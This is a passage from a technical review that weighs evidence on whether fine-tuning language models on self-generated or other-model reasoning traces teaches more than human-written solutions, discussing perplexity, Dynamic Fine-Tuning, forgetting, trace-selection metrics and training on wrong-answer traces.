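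The matched test includes only questions that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. Some of these can be hard, since a model that solves a question once in every fifty attempts still has a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32. But the test leaves out about 2,500 questions that the model never solved, and the model may learn the most from human solutions to those. In practice, anyone choosing between the two kinds of data would have human solutions to all 7,500 questions. The test shows which solution is the better training example when the model can already write a correct one, but it doesn't cover the remaining third.

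Finally, the result could be partly due to chance differences between training runs. When Singh and colleagues varied the number of questions in another experiment with PaLM 2-L, accuracy was slightly lower with 4,000 questions than with 2,000. They thought this might be due to variance between runs, but repeating the runs would have cost too much. Such variance can be large. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its own correct solutions reached 60.1% on easy and medium problems with one random seed and 55.7% with another. On hard problems, its accuracy varied by 4 to 8 points depending on the seeds for training and data.

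Human and generated datasets can also differ unintentionally in small details of the training recipe that can affect the results. Chaudhry at first trained on self-generated traces without the token that marks the end of a solution. Up to 36% of the model's validation answers then hit the length limit, and Chaudhry had to redo all the runs in that first search for good settings.

The matched test is therefore good evidence that a model can learn more from its own correct solutions than from human ones when the two sets contain the same number of solutions to the same questions. It is much weaker evidence of how much more the model learns, and it doesn't show why.

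### A small model and a larger model's solutions

Singh and colleagues hypothesize that this is because a model's own solutions are "more in-distribution" than human ones, meaning closer to what the model would write anyway. Another of their experiments fits the simplest form of this hypothesis poorly. They trained the small PaLM 2-S on PaLM 2-L's solutions to MATH problems, and it learned more from these than from its own. If closeness were all that mattered, PaLM 2-S should have learned more from its own solutions, since nothing is closer to a model's distribution than its own samples.

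But PaLM 2-L could solve more problems, so its solutions covered more questions, and Singh and colleagues think this is the likely cause. PaLM 2-S may have gained from seeing more questions with solutions, even if it learned less from each one. To settle this, they would have had to limit both sets to the questions PaLM 2-S could solve, as they did for the human solutions.

The PaLM 2 results support the claim that model-generated solutions are better fine-tuning data than human-written ones, but they give some evidence against the separate claim that a model's own solutions are better than those from any other source.

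### Newer models

PaLM 2-L solved well under half of the MATH test problems even after ReST-EM. Models from 2025 and 2026 have usually been trained on far more step-by-step reasoning before fine-tuning, so the comparison may give different results for them.

The closest recent parallel is in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper about teaching models to judge their own confidence. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B solved 92.5% of GSM8K test questions. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions lowered this to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on the model's first correct solution to each question raised it to 94.6%. Each set had at most one solution per question, so the comparison is close to the matched design, although only the self-generated set excluded questions for which the model produced no correct solution.

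On a test set of this size, the gain of two points is only about twice its standard error, but the loss of nine points is far too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen. The result also differs in kind from the PaLM 2 result, because Singh and colleagues started from a base model and tested which solutions taught it more. Qwen3-4B could already solve nearly all of these problems in its own way, and the short GSM8K solutions, with their calculator notes, made it worse. *Know When You're Wrong* attributes the loss to the disruption of an established reasoning style, which would mean that the self-generated solutions did better mainly because they disrupted that style less.

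Another recent comparison also holds the questions fixed. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports training on human solutions to 50 problems, in several increasingly detailed and structured versions. The resulting models did about as well as models trained on ordinary model-written solutions when the most common of 64 answers counted, but much worse on single attempts. They could often find the right answer, but less consistently. The paper suggests that the human solutions vary more in style. Because the model-written solutions were not self-generated, this result supports only the broader claim about machine traces.

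Other experiments include no human solutions but test whether training on a model's own correct traces helps at all, and often it doesn't. In *SeRL* (2025), LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 47.6% to 44.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, after training on its own correct solutions. Training on solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct raised it to 49.0%. On a test of word problems with tables, its own solutions raised its score from 46.4% to 50.6%, but the other model's raised it to 66.1%. *SeRL* gives two possible reasons for the drop: the model's own solutions are of limited quality, and it had already mastered the questions it could solve.

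*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) reports a similar lack of progress on a recommendation task. The model, already trained on a teacher's traces, made eight attempts at each of 6,000 prompts. It then trained on the first correct attempt for each prompt, which was available for about a third of the prompts. Its test score was 0.225 before this training and 0.223 after, with a 95% confidence interval for the change from −0.028 to +0.023. Keeping one correct solution per question, as in the matched test, did not detectably improve this model, though it had also had more training beforehand than the PaLM 2 base models.

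A stronger teacher isn't always better either. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) compares 15,000 training examples from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, with 15,000 correct solutions that the target model generated itself. The DeepSeek-R1 solutions made Qwen3-4B-Instruct worse on some tests, including AMOBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the coding test LiveCodeBench. The model's own solutions helped very little on the harder tasks. Revisions that the model generated from its own attempts, given whether each attempt was correct, worked better than both. Training on just 6,000 of them raised its average accuracy by 7.8%. These revisions are also self-generated, but they include mistakes and their corrections, which a filter for correct answers would normally remove.

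*ReST-RL* (2025), a successor to ReST for programming tasks, selects promising beginnings of solutions by their reward and has the model write new endings for them. It then trains the model on those endings with reinforcement learning, so it too uses filtered samples for something other than imitation.

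## Familiarity: does low perplexity explain the advantage?

Singh and colleagues suggested that a model learns more from its own solutions because they are closer to what it would write. Ren and colleagues made this idea testable and extended it to machine-written traces in general. They argue that traces from any language model, not just its own, are more familiar to a model than human ones, and that a model learns more from familiar traces. If both claims are true, familiarity explains at least part of the advantage of machine-written traces. They do not claim that familiarity is enough by itself, since the traces also have to be correct.

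### Do models find machine-written traces more familiar?

Ren and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B on sets of up to 1,000 examples. Before training, they measured the perplexity of solutions written by humans, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Under Mistral, the human GSM8K solutions had a perplexity of 4.54 and GPT-4's had 2.35. For MATH algebra, the figures were 5.83 and 2.20. The gap was widest on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with explanations written by people, where the figures were 51.3 and 6.35. The pattern was the same under Llama 2, but the gaps were smaller.

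It is less clear why GPT-4's writing is so predictable to Mistral. Ren and colleagues mention overlapping pretraining data and a hypothesis that different AI models converge on similar representations, but they test neither. Machine authorship also doesn't guarantee familiarity. When GPT-4 restated the human GSM8K solutions in its own words, their perplexity under Mistral rose slightly, from 4.54 to 4.77. Still, the first premise generally holds for these datasets.

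### Do models learn more from familiar traces?

Mistral solved 41.3% of the GSM8K test questions before fine-tuning, 43.4% after fine-tuning on human solutions, and 59.7% after fine-tuning on GPT-4's solutions. Llama 2 solved 36.4% after fine-tuning on the human solutions and 42.8% after fine-tuning on GPT-4's. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of familiarity, because the human and GPT-4 solutions also differ in length, detail and method.

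To hold the content fixed, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each question and then paraphrase its own answer. They put the version with lower perplexity, the more familiar one, in one training set and the other version in a second. Mistral reached 60.0% on GSM8K with the familiar set (perplexity 2.20) and 54.7% with the less familiar set (perplexity 5.58). On algebra, it reached 30.3% and 23.1%, respectively. They repeated the experiment with Claude's answers, with Llama 2 and with ECQA, and the familiar set did better in all twelve comparisons, though once by only 0.1 points.

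This is good evidence that wording matters, but it may not isolate the effect of familiarity. The results for Claude's more familiar set match those for its direct answers in every case, so that set probably consisted almost entirely of original answers, and the less familiar set almost entirely of paraphrases. A paraphrase made on request may be clumsier or less precise than the original, which could lower accuracy even if familiarity had no effect.

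The experiment also limits how much of the advantage familiarity can explain. GPT-4's less familiar answers had higher perplexity under Mistral than the human solutions did (5.58 versus 4.54), yet training on them produced a model that scored 11 points higher. Training on Claude's less familiar answers, with a perplexity of 5.96, still gave a 6-point advantage over the human solutions. So on GSM8K, most of GPT-4's advantage remained even when its text was less familiar than the human text, while on algebra more of it was lost.

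Ren and colleagues also tested the usual explanation, that machine-written solutions are better training data because they are more detailed. They asked GPT-4 and Claude to write step-by-step answers, and to expand human solutions by adding detail to each step while keeping the original wording. The table gives some of the results for Mistral, with accuracy in per cent.

| Training set | GSM8K perplexity | GSM8K accuracy | Algebra perplexity | Algebra accuracy |
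|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 4.54 | 43.4 | 5.83 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4's direct answers | 2.35 | 59.7 | 2.20 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4's step-by-step answers | 2.27 | 57.4 | 2.25 | 23.9 |
| Human solutions reworded by GPT-4 | 4.77 | 47.1 | 3.51 | 31.0 |
| Human solutions expanded by GPT-4 | 2.59 | 50.6 | 2.62 | 22.3 |
| Claude's direct answers | 2.36 | 58.6 | 2.24 | 27.7 |
| Human solutions reworded by Claude | 2.90 | 61.4 | 2.80 | 24.2 |
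| Human solutions expanded by Claude | 2.01 | 52.3 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

More detail did not reliably help. GPT-4's step-by-step algebra answers average 452 tokens, compared with 329 for its direct answers, but Mistral scored about six points lower when fine-tuned on the step-by-step answers. The expanded human solutions were even longer and led to even lower scores.

But the same rows also contain evidence against perplexity as the explanation. The step-by-step algebra answers were about as familiar to Mistral as the direct ones. On GSM8K, Claude's expanded human solutions had the lowest perplexity in the table and gave 52.3% accuracy, while its reworded human solutions had a higher perplexity and gave 61.4%, the best result. On algebra, GPT-4's reworded human solutions did as well as its direct answers, despite a perplexity of 3.51 compared with 2.20. Differences of two or three points could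 be chance, since the standard error is about 1.4 points on the GSM8K test and 1.6 on the smaller algebra test, but the nine-point difference between the two Claude sets is unlikely to be.

Ren and colleagues suspect that prompts for extra detail produce text that doesn't suit the model's linguistic or logical preferences. They may be right, but perplexity was supposed to measure this mismatch and failed to. One likely reason is that perplexity averages over tokens, so the easy-to-predict restatements in an expanded solution lower it.

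### The model's own traces

None of the results so far come from self-generated traces. Ren and colleagues tested such traces only with Mistral, and the gains were much smaller. The next table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training set for Mistral-7B | GSM8K | Algebra | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 18.5 | 50.4 |
| Human solutions | 43.4 | 20.6 | 68.0 |
| Mistral's own correct solutions | 44.9 | 25.7 | 58.6 |
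| The same, plus human solutions where Mistral failed | 49.1 | 22.7 | 57.8 |
| Human solutions rewritten by Mistral | 51.0 | 19.6 | 69.0 |
| Mistral's solutions, corrected by GPT-4 | 56.2 | 31.4 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4's direct answers | 59.7 | 30.2 | 72.2 |

Mistral scored 1.5 points higher on GSM8K when fine-tuned on its own correct solutions than on human ones, a difference within chance, and 5.1 points higher on algebra. On ECQA it scored 9.4 points lower. Ren and colleagues read the ECQA traces and found that many reached the right option without sound reasoning. STaR produced the same kind of false positive on multiple-choice questions. The large gains that the paper is often cited for therefore came from GPT-4 and Claude data, and the paper is only weak evidence that a model learns best from its own outputs.

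The rewritten human solutions are better evidence for familiarity, because no stronger model was involved. On GSM8K, training on 737 rewritings raised Mistral's score to 51.0%, compared with 43.4% for training on all 1,000 originals. Mistral may have added steps and dropped the calculator notes as it rewrote, so the rewriting may have changed more than style. On algebra, only 240 rewritings passed the filter. Training on those gave 19.6%, and training on the human solutions to the same 240 questions gave 17.4%. Both are close to Mistral's 18.5% without fine-tuning, so the algebra comparison adds little evidence.

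GPT-4 produced the corrected solutions by changing as few words as possible in Mistral's wrong answers. One question asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. Mistral counted two letters a week and got 312 pages. GPT-4 kept the friendly opening and most of the phrasing, but changed the count to four letters a week and the answer to 624. The corrected GSM8K set had a perplexity of 1.67, well below that of GPT-4's direct answers, yet Mistral scored slightly lower on GSM8K after training on it than after training on the direct answers, and about the same on algebra.

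A more telling comparison is with Mistral's own correct solutions, which are in much the same style. Training on these gave 44.9% on GSM8K, compared with 56.2% for the corrected set. The corrected set also included the questions Mistral had failed, for which GPT-4 had repaired the reasoning. Both sets had familiar wording, so the extra 11 points must have come from the additional questions and GPT-4's corrections.

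### Why unexpected text might teach badly

The policy gradient from the discussion of STaR offers a way to see what happens when SFT meets an unlikely text. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT update in the form of a reinforcement-learning update. For a question x with a demonstrated solution y\*, SFT moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log p(y\* | x). An indicator turns this into a sum over every text y that the model could write:

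∇ log p(y\* | x) = Σ_y 1(y = y\*) · ∇ log p(y | x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p(y | x) changes nothing, but it makes the sum an average over the model's own samples:

∇ log p(y\* | x) = E_{y∼p} [ (1(y = y\*) / p(y | x)) · ∇ log p(y | x) ]

The policy gradient has the same form, but with a reward in place of 1(y = y\*)/p(y | x). SFT therefore acts like reinforcement learning in which the demonstrated text gets a reward equal to the inverse of its probability and every other text gets zero. A demonstration with probability 0.5 gets a reward of 2, and one with probability 0.01 gets 100. Wu and colleagues argue that the very large rewards for improbable texts make training unstable and push the model to fit those texts exactly, at the expense of generalization.

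A text with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100 but turns up in only one sample out of a hundred, so the weight exactly cancels its rarity and SFT gives every demonstration the same total weight. Reinforcement learning would rarely sample such a text and so would hardly train the model towards it, whereas SFT does. The size of the update also depends on the gradient of the log probability. A model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities, and SFT raises the score of the demonstrated token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. This factor is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.1 for one with probability 0.9, so SFT raises the score of the unexpected token about ten times as much, rather than a hundred times.

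Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies the loss on each token by the token's current probability, p. The push becomes proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and close to zero for very unexpected tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a large collection of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 31.6% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. On the one made up of Olympiad problems, ordinary SFT lowered accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 27.1%.

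This supports the mechanism more strongly than the perplexity comparisons do, because the training texts stayed the same and only the weight on unexpected tokens changed. The tokens to which the trained model still assigned the lowest probability were generally punctuation and connecting words such as "the" and "let". Much of what SFT had been forcing the model to learn may therefore have been another writer's habits of phrasing.

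The method works only when it weights individual tokens. Weighting each solution by its overall probability left accuracy at 15.8%, because that probability is always tiny. Under Mistral, a typical human-written GSM8K solution (129 tokens, perplexity 4.54) has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁵, and a typical GPT-4 solution has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁷.

In the same paper, Wu and colleagues also sampled four solutions per question from the untrained Qwen model and kept the correct ones, about 140,000 in all. Ordinary SFT on these self-generated traces gave 24.0%, six points more than on the NuminaMath solutions. With Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the model's own solutions gave 35.4%, and their lead shrank to just under four points. If the weight on unexpected tokens fully explained the advantage, removing it should have closed the gap. However, the self-generated set was larger and had been filtered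 for correct answers, so the remaining lead may have nothing to do with familiarity.

Unexpected tokens can also include what the model most needs to learn. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people asked and Wikipedia can answer, ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.1%. Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives less weight to low-probability tokens, which include names and dates the model doesn't know as well as unusual phrasing.

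### Forgetting

Training on unfamiliar text can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, Mistral solved 41.3% of GSM8K questions before training. It solved 25.8% after training on the human explanations in ECQA and 46.2% after training on GPT-4's explanations of the same questions. Llama 2 fell from 35.0% to 13.2% with the human explanations and rose to 37.9% with GPT-4's. The effect appeared even when both tasks were mathematical. Training on human algebra solutions lowered Mistral's GSM8K score to 26.4%, while training on GPT-4's raised it to 55.3%.

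Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts this kind of loss. They trained models on a new task with SFT or reinforcement learning, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on questions from the new task. Models whose answers to those questions changed more during training also lost more performance on the unrelated benchmarks. In the language-model experiments, a simple curve fitted to this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

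Shenfeld and colleagues also studied the relationship in a small image model trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so there were many ways to solve the task. SFT on an arbitrary choice of correct labels made the model forget more of an earlier task, recognising clothes, than reinforcement learning did. But when they chose the correct labels closest to what the model already predicted, the model forgot less with SFT than with reinforcement learning, so the choice of labels mattered more than the training algorithm.

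In one of their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on its own correct answers to science questions. Its drift from the original model and its forgetting were about as small as with GRPO, and much smaller than with SFT on external answers. This training drew fresh samples from the model as it changed, whereas STaR and ReST-EM sample in large batches, so their traces become slightly out of date during each round.

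Fine-tuning on a model's own samples, filtered for correctness, changes the model little because no other distribution of correct answers is closer to the model's own. This follows from the E-step of ReST-EM, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove the same result. Human solutions may be just as correct, but training on them moves the model further than correctness requires.

Less forgetting could explain part of the apparent advantage in learning. GSM8K was not new to Mistral, so the model's score after training reflects both what it learned from the traces and what it forgot. Mistral might have learned a fair amount from human solutions while losing some existing skills, for a net gain of two points.

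Perplexity before training does not reliably predict forgetting. GPT-4's expansions of the human ECQA explanations had a perplexity of 5.08 under Llama 2, slightly lower than the 5.33 of GPT-4's direct answers. Yet training on the expansions cut Llama 2's GSM8K score to 13.5%, about as low as training on the human explanations did. Shenfeld and colleagues predict forgetting from how far the model has moved by the end of training, which a measurement on the text beforehand can only approximate. They do not explain why a large movement on one task disrupts others, and they tested only small and medium-sized models.

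### What the most familiar text can teach

The familiarity hypothesis has a simple limiting case. Suppose a model trains on its own samples with no filter at all. No other author's text fits its distribution as closely, so if familiarity were what makes a text instructive, these samples should be excellent training data. In fact their expected effect is zero. Averaged over everything that the model might write, the SFT update is

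E_{y∼p} [ ∇ log p(y | x) ] = Σ_y p(y | x) · ∇p(y | x) / p(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y p(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities cancel, leaving the gradient of their sum, which is zero because the sum is always one. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. When it samples "yes", SFT raises the score of "yes" by an amount proportional to 0.2. When it samples "no", SFT lowers that score by an amount proportional to 0.8. The model samples "yes" four times as often as "no", so on average the score doesn't change.

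Training on a finite batch of the model's own samples still changes the model a little, because the samples' gradients don't cancel exactly, but the direction of the change is random. Greedy decoding gives text with lower perplexity than ordinary samples. Training on that text changes the model in a consistent direction, making outputs that were already likely more likely, whether they are right or wrong.

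Familiar text can therefore be easy to learn from, but familiarity adds no information about how to solve a problem. In STaR and ReST-EM, that information comes from the filter. The derivation of ReST-EM shows that the filtered distribution differs from the model's own by −log p(O = 1 | x), where p(O = 1 | x) is the model's chance of solving the question. This difference is 0.5 bits for a question the model solves 70% of the time and 5 bits for one it solves once in 32 attempts. It is zero for a question the model always solves, so the model learns nothing from the filter on such questions, however fluent its solutions are. A trace written by a person or a stronger model can contain a step the model would never have found, which is necessarily unfamiliar to it.

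### Choosing traces by how well they fit

If familiar traces are easier to learn from and novel ones contain more to learn, the best traces should be familiar enough to learn easily but still contain something new. Since 2025, several papers have tried to select such traces from a pool. Most choose among traces written by different models, so they provide little evidence about human solutions, but they do test how much familiarity helps.

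Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, proposed the simplest selection rule, GRAPE. They collected answers to the same questions from several models, checked them, and kept those to which the target model gave the highest probability. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5% on coding and mathematics tests after training on the selected answers, and 38.8% after training on answers from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the pool. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.7% and 42.9%, respectively. Training on three times as many randomly chosen answers also gave worse results than training on the selected ones. On a broader collection of instructions, the selected responses beat a random choice from the same pool by 2.5 to 3.8 points, depending on the model.

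In these experiments, all the candidates came from other models or existing datasets. Zhang and colleagues warned that the rule fails at its extreme, when a model is trained on text from its own distribution. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on solutions by Llama 3.1 70B, and it solved 18.2% of MATH problems. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on new solutions written by the trained Mistral, and it solved 15.9%. In a similar experiment, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.4% on the coding and mathematics tests, compared with 36.8% when trained on the original dataset. Zhang and colleagues attributed the lower scores to less varied solutions.

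*Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Fine-tuning on low-perplexity traces improved the target model more than fine-tuning on high-perplexity or random ones. The target model's own traces had the lowest perplexity, yet the paper attributes better results to letting the target model choose among a stronger teacher's continuations while the teacher writes.

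Another line of work keeps the goal of familiarity but replaces perplexity as its measure. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, observe that a step-by-step or repetitive style can lower perplexity even when the target model would hardly ever write that way. Perplexity can also be too high for a good solution, because a model may know the reasoning well but spread its probability over many possible wordings. In principle, they suggest, the familiarity of a solution ŷ is its average similarity s to the solutions that the model itself might write:

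F(ŷ) = E_{y∼p} [ s(y, ŷ) ]

Their practical substitute is *self-aligned perplexity*, which measures the candidate's perplexity after a prompt that includes the model's own answer to a different question. This example of the model's style makes text unlike its usual writing less probable. On GSM8K, for example, Mistral reached 62.7% accuracy after training on step-by-step solutions and 59.2% after training on Claude's direct answers. Ordinary perplexity wrongly favored Claude's answers (1.96, against 2.09 for the step-by-step solutions), while self-aligned perplexity correctly favored the step-by-step solutions (2.26, against 2.45 for Claude's answers).

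Choosing a method of generating answers for each task brought a modest overall benefit. Ren, Chen and Liu used 50 examples to make this choice for each of a wide range of tasks, and the resulting models averaged 64.2%, compared with 63.0% across all the methods. Always using Claude's direct answers came within 0.7 points of the selected methods. The choice made a larger difference on tasks where the model still gained a lot from more training data. For Qwen2.5-7B on a set of tool-use problems, scores ranged from 33.9% to 45.7% depending on the method.

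In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, which does not assume that more familiar traces are always better. They trained five base models on long traces by eleven reasoning models. Qwen-2.5-7B assigned the lowest average surprisal, the logarithm of perplexity, to traces by Magistral-Small (0.55), and scored 47.6% on four mathematics benchmarks after training on them. It scored 52.0% after training on the slightly more surprising traces by Qwen-3-8B (0.65), but only 42.7% after training on the much more surprising ones by GPT-OSS-20B (1.36).

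Yang and colleagues argue that a useful token has a low probability but still ranks near the top of the model's predictions. Their measure divides a token's rank by its surprisal, −log p, and lower values are better. A token with probability 0.1 and rank 2 has a surprisal of 2.3 and a ratio of 0.9. A token with probability 0.9 and rank 1 has a surprisal of 0.105 and a ratio of 9.5, so text that the model would probably generate anyway scores poorly. A token with probability 0.001 and rank 200 also scores poorly, with a ratio of 29, because it is far from what the model predicts. For a whole trace, they divide the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals, which stops the many near-certain tokens from dominating the score.

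The ranking of traces by this ratio closely matched how much the models learned from them, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement) across 55 pairs of models. That is impressive, but Yang and colleagues arrived at the ratio through intuition and a simulation rather than deriving it from a theory of learning. They also didn't include human-written traces, where a low rank might come from a calculator note as easily as from a gap in the reasoning.

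Whether low-perplexity answers make better training data may depend on the model and on how long it trains. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) had two large models answer each of about 12,000 mathematics problems. They then trained five smaller models on either the most probable or the least probable answer to each problem. After one pass through the data, training on the probable answers gave higher scores on nearly every benchmark for all five models. After five passes, it still gave much higher scores for the smallest model, with 57.6% against 44.4% on MATH. For the 8-billion-parameter model, however, training on the improbable answers now gave higher scores on nine of ten benchmarks.

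Most of the 8-billion-parameter model's differences were small, and each figure is the best of 20 checkpoints, which raises the scores on both sides. Besides size, the models differed in their generation of the Qwen family, and some had specialised training in mathematics. Even so, the early lead of familiar text matters for Ren and colleagues' results, because a comparison after a short run on 1,000 examples may favour traces that a model learns quickly.

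One recent comparison, on summarising long legal opinions, does include human text. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports that models learned more from summaries by Qwen3-14B than from those by GPT-5-mini or by legal experts. For four sizes of target model, the three sources ranked in the same order by perplexity as by training results. With only three sources, the match could be a coincidence, and summarising is a different skill from solving a problem. Here, too, the most useful text came from a model other than the one being trained.

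One can also rewrite unfamiliar traces instead of selecting familiar ones. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) does this for models that operate websites, where a stronger teacher model corrects the target model's actions. It defines the *perplexity premium* of a correction as its average surprisal per token minus that of the target model's own text in the same situation. Most of the surprisal in the raw corrections came from the explanations, and it reflected both the teacher's phrasing and its reasoning. The method therefore rewrites each correction in the target model's style before training, which is meant to remove the unfamiliar phrasing but keep the unfamiliar reasoning.

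## Style or correctness: what paraphrased and wrong solutions show

A trace's perplexity is a single score that combines the effects of its wording, its structure (the kinds of steps and their order) and any errors. To find out which of these matters, researchers have changed one and left the rest of the trace mostly unchanged. Chandra and colleagues ran the widest set of such comparisons. Most surprisingly, they found that models often learned more from machine-written traces with wrong final answers than from correct human solutions.

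### Training on wrong answers

Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned the base models Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Most of the machine-written traces came from the much larger Gemma-2-27B, so the study is mainly evidence about teacher-generated traces. For each problem, they picked one teacher trace with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, where both existed. Besides MATH and GSM8K, they used MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python tasks with human-written programs. They also used Countdown, which has no human solutions and requires the model to combine three or four given numbers to make a target number.

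The table gives each model's best test accuracy (in per cent) during training. The "untrained" column gives the model's score before training, with either zero or four worked examples in the prompt, whichever was better.

| Task and target model | Untrained | Human | Paraphrased human | Teacher, correct | Teacher, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 19 |
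| MATH-500, Gemma-2-9B | – | 30 | 37 | 34 | 32 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 19 | – | 22 | 23 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 | 56 | – | 52 | 53 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 29 | – | 38 | 40 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 39 | – | 58 | 59 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69 | 70 | – | 70 | 69 |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | – | 22 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40 | 45 | 49 | 43 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 28 | 46 | 47 | 45 |
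| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | 6 | – | – | 36 | 16 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | – | – | 38 | 21 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | – | – | 34 | 18 |

The human solutions are a weak baseline. Llama fine-tuned on them scored no higher on MATH-500 or GSM8K than the original model did with four worked examples in its prompt, and the same was true of Gemma-2-2B on MATH-500. Fine-tuning on the teacher's traces raised both models above that level, whether or not the traces' answers were right.

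The differences on MATH-500 are small, and with 500 problems the standard error is nearly two points. But Chandra and colleagues repeated the Gemma-2-2B runs with five random seeds and got averages of 16.2% for the human solutions, 18.3% for the wrong traces and 22.3% for the correct ones, with standard deviations below one point. The wrong traces also beat the human solutions by two or three points in all six combinations of batch size and learning rate they tried. This ranking is therefore unlikely to be due to luck in training, although every run used the same 500 test problems.

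The GSM8K differences are much larger, but the training data has its own problems. Gemma-2-27B gave wrong answers to only 594 training problems, so Chandra and colleagues cut each training set to 594 examples. The wrong traces therefore cover problems that Gemma sometimes failed, while the correct traces cover a random sample of the problems it could solve. This may have made the wrong set harder and more instructive. The wrong set may also include correct solutions. If GSM8K's answers are mistaken for 1% of its 7,473 training problems, the filter could have mislabeled about 75 of the 594 traces.

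The MBPP training sets had only 354 examples each, and the test had 200 tasks, which gives a standard error of about three points. The small lead of the wrong programs over the human ones for Gemma and Llama could therefore be chance, but the 17-point lead for Qwen is too large to be chance. In mathematics, however, Qwen gained little from any training set. It could already solve over half of the MATH-500 problems, and no machine-written set, including traces from larger Qwen models, raised it above the 56% it reached with human solutions.

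Reporting each model's best score also makes some results look stronger than they are. Llama averaged 15% on MATH-500 with the wrong traces, 17% with the human solutions and 18% with the correct traces, so by this measure the wrong traces no longer beat the human solutions. For Gemma-2-2B, the averages are in the same order as the best scores.

Chandra and colleagues also trained the models on their own MATH traces. Gemma-2-2B reached 19% with its own correct traces, 15% with its own wrong ones and 17% with the human solutions. The figures for Llama were 23%, 20% and 19%. The models' own correct traces therefore did somewhat better than the human solutions, and for Llama they did as well as the teacher's. The claim that wrong traces are better training data than human solutions has much weaker support when the model writes the traces itself, since the wrong traces did worse than the human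 solutions for Gemma and only one point better for Llama.

### What a wrong trace contains

A trace that ends in a wrong answer can still contain correct steps. In one GSM8K problem, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, one of which tears and loses half its contents. In its wrong trace, the teacher correctly calculates that each bag holds 6 kilos and that the torn one has 3 left, but then counts 3 kilos instead of 6 for each untouched bag and gets 12 kilos instead of 21. A model fine-tuned on this trace therefore trains on three correct steps and one wrong one.

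A trace with a wrong answer sometimes contains better reasoning than one with the right answer. In the earlier course-selection problem, the correct trace reaches its answer by counting the same three programmes three times. The teacher's wrong trace correctly splits the programmes into those with both mathematics courses, those with only algebra and those with only geometry. It then gives "3 choose 2" as 6 instead of 3 and reaches a total of 15. Filtering by final answer would keep the first trace and discard the second.

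Chandra and colleagues read ten correct-answer and ten wrong-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B to see how common this is. Four of the correct-answer traces had flawed reasoning, and six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were two and seven. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the "correct" and "wrong" sets differ less in reasoning quality than their names imply.

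The final answer matters more in Countdown. To make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86, a correct trace takes 86 − 50 = 36, adds 63 to get 99, and subtracts 42. The wrong trace tries some differences and settles on 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31. Its arithmetic can be correct, but it never shows a successful search, which is the skill the task requires. All three models tested scored 16 to 20 points higher when trained on correct traces than on wrong ones. Both sets came from the same teacher and contained 7,131 traces each, so neither authorship nor the number of examples can explain the difference.

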